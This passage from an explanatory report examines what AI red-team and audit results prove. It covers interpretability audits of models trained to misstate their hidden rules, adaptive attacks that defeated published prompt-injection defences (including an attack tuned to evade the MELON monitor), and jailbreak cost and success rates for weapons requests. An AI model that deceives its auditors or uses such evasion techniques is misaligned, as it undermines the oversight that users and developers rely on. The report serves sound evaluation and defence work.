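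In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier comparisons may have credited white-box tools with revealing things the tester could have learned by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions under hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their rule honestly, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a false one. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly; random guessing would get about 50%.

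| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the model was honest. When it was silent or misleading, only the gradient methods gave a consistent improvement. Zhong and colleagues think this is because a gradient measures how much each fact affects the decision. The logit lens mostly showed which fact the model was processing, whether or not the rule used it.

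The best gradient method helped by only about four or five points, partly because the agent also had to work out exact thresholds, such as how old a car could be. In the models without explanations, the method helped much more with identifying which facts mattered, raising the agent's score by 16.8 points. It also helped more when the agent had seen only three decisions, giving it a lead of about ten points in prediction. Inside access may be most useful to testers who have little time or can send few queries.

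### How the test models affect the results

In all of these comparisons, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and how they planted it can change which tools seem to work. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some of their models on very little besides the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding a secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The clear signal for "smile" came from a similar kind of model, so the same effect may partly explain it.

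Crude training can also have the opposite effect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that, across 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability, as measured by a test of general knowledge (r = 0.76). They also retrained 80 of the car-buying models from Pando by a different method, and the logit lens tended to improve more on models that regained more general ability. Damage from the original training may explain some of the tool's poor results in Pando, but a correlation can't prove this, and the 19 models had only three different quirks among them.

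Nobody knows how well these results apply to faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a tool that helps an auditor find an implanted behaviour may not help with a naturally occurring one. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their own models are easier to audit than real ones, because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that develops throughout training may be spread more widely.

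## How much does a red-team result prove?

A successful attack proves that the system has a flaw, whatever access the testers have, but a failed one leaves its security unknown, as Anderson said of tiger teams in 1972. After a run of failures, statistics can put a limit on how often an attack could work, provided certain assumptions hold.

### A thousand failures

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests to the chatbot that should refuse to write phishing emails, and it refuses them all. Let p be the chance that any one request succeeds. If p is the same for every request and the requests are independent, the chance that n requests all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5%:

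(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and 3/n is an upper limit on p with 95% confidence. For 1,000 refusals, the limit is 0.3%. A chatbot that complied at that rate would write 3,000 phishing emails in response to a million such requests.

An attacker may need only one success. The chance of at least one in k tries is

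1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per try is 0.3%, which the tester's 1,000 refusals do not rule out, the attacker's chance is 95%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 58,000 refusals in a row.

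Both formulas assume independence, meaning that the result of one try does not affect the chance of success on the next. Attackers violate this assumption by adapting each try to the result of the last. If the chatbot refuses because a request mentions fraud, the attacker leaves out the word. If it writes half an email, the attacker asks for the other half. The chance of success therefore tends to rise with each try, and a calculation based on the first try overstates the system's safety. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the method and share it. The developer can also learn from the attempts and close the attacker's account, but the attacker may open another.

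A tester can violate the assumption by accident. If the 1,000 requests were ten wordings sent 100 times each, and success depends mostly on the wording, the requests provide little more evidence than ten tries would. Ten failures in a row show only that p is probably below 26%.

Planted flaws also help in judging how much a clean result proves, because they can be used to measure how often a method finds a flaw that is there. In the AI Cyber Challenge, Atlantis found 43 of 63 planted flaws. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of containing one flaw of this kind. If Atlantis searches it and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 24%. With a method that finds only one flaw in five, it would fall to about 44%. Real flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, so these figures are rough.

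### What a fuzzer has probably missed

A fuzzer's records can help a tester estimate how much of a program's behaviour the fuzzer hasn't reached. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's search for species, where each input is like a sighting and each path through the program is like a species. An ecologist who has seen many species only once has probably missed others, and the same is true of a fuzzer that has reached many paths only once.

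The estimate uses a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The estimate works because an input picked at random from the n and run last would discover a new path only if no other input had taken that path, which is true of f inputs out of n. If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 50 paths have turned up only once, the estimate is one in 200,000. At 10,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find a new path about every 20 seconds, so the tester would have good reason to let it continue.

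The estimate applies only to the fuzzer that produced the inputs. If a random fuzzer sends 10 million messages to the toy program that checks for OPEN, the program will almost certainly reject them all. Every message then takes the same path, so f and the estimate are both zero. That is nearly right for the fuzzer's next message, which has a one in 4.3 billion chance of getting through, but it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who reads the code and sends OPEN.

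Coverage-guided fuzzers also violate the formula's assumptions, because each input they keep makes it easier to hit flaws near the code that input reached. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the simple estimates of remaining risk are much too low for such fuzzers, and they proposed corrected ones.

*Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found that doubling the number of machines roughly halves the time a fuzzer needs to find the same bugs again. But finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, probably because the fuzzer finds the easy bugs first and each remaining one takes many more inputs to hit. If each extra bug requires twice as many machines, a tester who uses ten machines for a day would need 320 to find five more bugs in a day.

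This is fairly good news for a defender who has already fuzzed a program thoroughly, because on the same assumption an attacker with the same fuzzer and ten times as many machines would find only about three more bugs. But a different method can be much more productive. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, mostly with help from language models.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

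Researchers who propose a defence for a language model often test it on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences.

The automated attacks worked in a loop somewhat like AFL's, except that the program kept the attacks that scored best. One version used a language model to rewrite the most promising attacks, and another used the scores to train the model that wrote the attacks.

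Two defences against prompt injection were designed to keep a model focused on the user's request. One marked which text the model could trust, and the other repeated the request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time, often by presenting the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's. Against a model trained to resist prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the separate filters, still failed 71% of the time.

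The results for a defence called MELON show how much an attacker can gain by knowing the design. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still tries to take the same actions, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. An attack search without a description of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With a description, the search produced instructions that applied only when the agent was not producing a summary, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

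Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them competed against one search method, but it shows that a failed automated attack is weak evidence of safety.

Nasr and colleagues designed their study to find out whether the defences could be broken, so it provides little evidence of how hard this would be for an ordinary criminal. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search used the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker often can't see. The researchers accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

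Fixed test sets mislead for several reasons. Developers can train a model on the attacks in the set, or on similar ones, so a good score may only reflect that training. Companies are also most likely to have blocked attacks that have circulated widely. And an attacker who fails with a known attack will change it. If 1,000 known attacks all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of attacks drawn from the same collection, but that bound doesn't cover other attacks.

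### What it costs to break a model

Nearly any safeguard can be broken with enough effort, so some testers now measure how much effort it takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Counting broken models would not have shown this improvement.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars by testing four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as playing a role or encoding the request, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful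 requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each one on eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half were tested on a larger sample, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set. FAR.AI then divided its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

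| Model | Found by random search (1,000 tried) | Found by the expert (500 tried) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be chance, and the order stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed their assumptions. The dollar figures are much less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks at $24. The full report also estimates that an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak and has to confirm that it works would spend $206, or $954 without the cheap first screening. For Gemini, the same method gives between $307 and $581 in the four areas where random search found anything,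 so whether the cost is "under $300" depends on how it is calculated.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound from the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of combinations may still work, which would be 300,000 working jailbreaks out of 100 million combinations. An attacker should therefore expect to try at least about 330 combinations before finding one that works. The bound is the same for Claude and GPT in every area, which suggests that it mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, and it can't show which of the two is stronger.

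Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The automatic grader missed a third of the real successes in biology when checked against human judgements. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses were probably less even than that, since ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

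FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, the kind that defeated the 12 published defences. It also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Grok and Gemini lacked protections that their competitors already had, but much weaker evidence that Claude and GPT could withstand a skilled attacker. FAR.AI likewise says that a model that fails its standard is below the state of the art, while one that passes may still be insecure.

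A low price for finding a jailbreak is also stronger evidence of weakness than a high price is of security. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, reusing it costs almost nothing, so a $14,000 search could be cheap for a group that shares the result. The figures cover only the cost of using the models, not the attacker's time or the work of building the tools.

### One attempt or fifteen

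The security company Gray Swan reports a different measure, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated in December 2026, gives this rate, p, for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The table also shows the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts. These figures are not Gray Swan's and are calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^15, which assumes that attempts are independent.

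| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, fifteen | Biological, one attempt | Biological, fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 19% | 2.9% | 36% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 29% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 59% | 6.2% | 62% |

A developer could truthfully say that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards stopped more than 98% of attempts on the chemical test, and a critic could say that a patient attacker has about a one in five chance of getting past them on the same test.

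The true figure for fifteen attempts could be much lower or higher than 59%. If 5.7% of the harmful requests always work on a model and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5.7% however many times each request is repeated. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the rate could exceed 59%. The ranking of two models can also change with the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of complying with any request on each attempt has a 26% chance of complying at least once in fifteen. Another model that always complies with the same 6% of requests and refuses the rest looks worse after one attempt but better after fifteen. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly.

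Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 shows how unrealistic it can be to assume that attempts are independent. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, produced any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably explains much of the difference. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the best attackers could do.

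These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan reports some breaks on every newer model in the table. Gray Swan counts a single successful attempt as a break, while FAR.AI counts a method as a universal jailbreak only if it works on most of the requests in an area. A model can therefore resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still occasionally give a harmful answer.

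### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Readers usually have to rely on the testers' account, since they can't repeat the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security.

Most of the published evidence comes from the developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations in them were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

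A red-team result can be accurate even if the developer paid for it. Owners of ordinary software also pay for penetration tests, and developers have good reason to want to know about flaws before attackers do. But an evaluator that depends on repeat business may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. Gray Swan sells testing to the companies in its published rankings. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The rankings apply the same benchmarks to many developers, so it would be hard for Gray Swan to favour all its customers at once. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate but also harder for others to check.

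The choice of what to test can matter more than payment, because an honest test of the wrong thing may reassure people as much as a test of the right one. If a developer asks only about chemical weapons, the report will not cover prompt injection. AISI argues that independent evaluators are valuable partly because they have no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to examine. But these evaluators still depend on developers for early access, and developers are more cautious about outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate".

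The right to publish affects which results the public sees. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Some review is reasonable, since a full report could contain working jailbreaks. FAR.AI redacted its own report for this reason and gave the developers a complete copy before publication. The danger is greater when the company can suppress a finding. Suppose a developer hires five teams, each with an independent 60% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one team misses it is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, so a developer that chooses which report to release will nearly always have one that doesn't mention the flaw.

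Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that independent researchers who test a model uninvited and find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in better arrangements for testers, but McGregor and colleagues had described a similar problem two years earlier. If some researchers keep quiet, the published record will make models look safer than they are.

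### What a usable report states

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Until there is one, readers need enough detail to judge each result for themselves. A report on the phishing chatbot should state:

- which version the team tested, on what dates, and which safeguards were on
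- which attacker the team imitated, and how much access, skill, time and money the team had
- what counted as an attempt and as a success, who judged the answers, and how often the judge was wrong in a sample that people checked
- how many attempts failed, how different they were from one another, and how the team decided when to stop
- whether the team knew how the defences worked and changed its attacks after they failed
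- what the team did not test
- who paid, who chose the scope, and what the developer could remove before publication

The date of a test matters because a developer can change its safeguards without announcing a new model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards changed from one day to the next. It also helps when a report states what the test left out, as SecureBio's report on some OpenAI models did. SecureBio found that the models regularly steered risky questions towards safer answers. But it had not systematically tried to jailbreak them, so it said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

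With these details, a reader can often work out what a clean result means. Suppose the chatbot's report lists no serious problems in 1,000 attempts. The reader might conclude that fewer than 0.3% of attempts would succeed. If the report also shows that the team sent each of 40 wordings 25 times, the reader can see that the team tried only 40 different ideas. If those wordings were a fair sample of what attackers would try, up to about 7% of attackers' wordings could still work reliably. If the team wrote all 40 in advance and never revised one after a refusal, the result sets no such limit for attackers who revise theirs.
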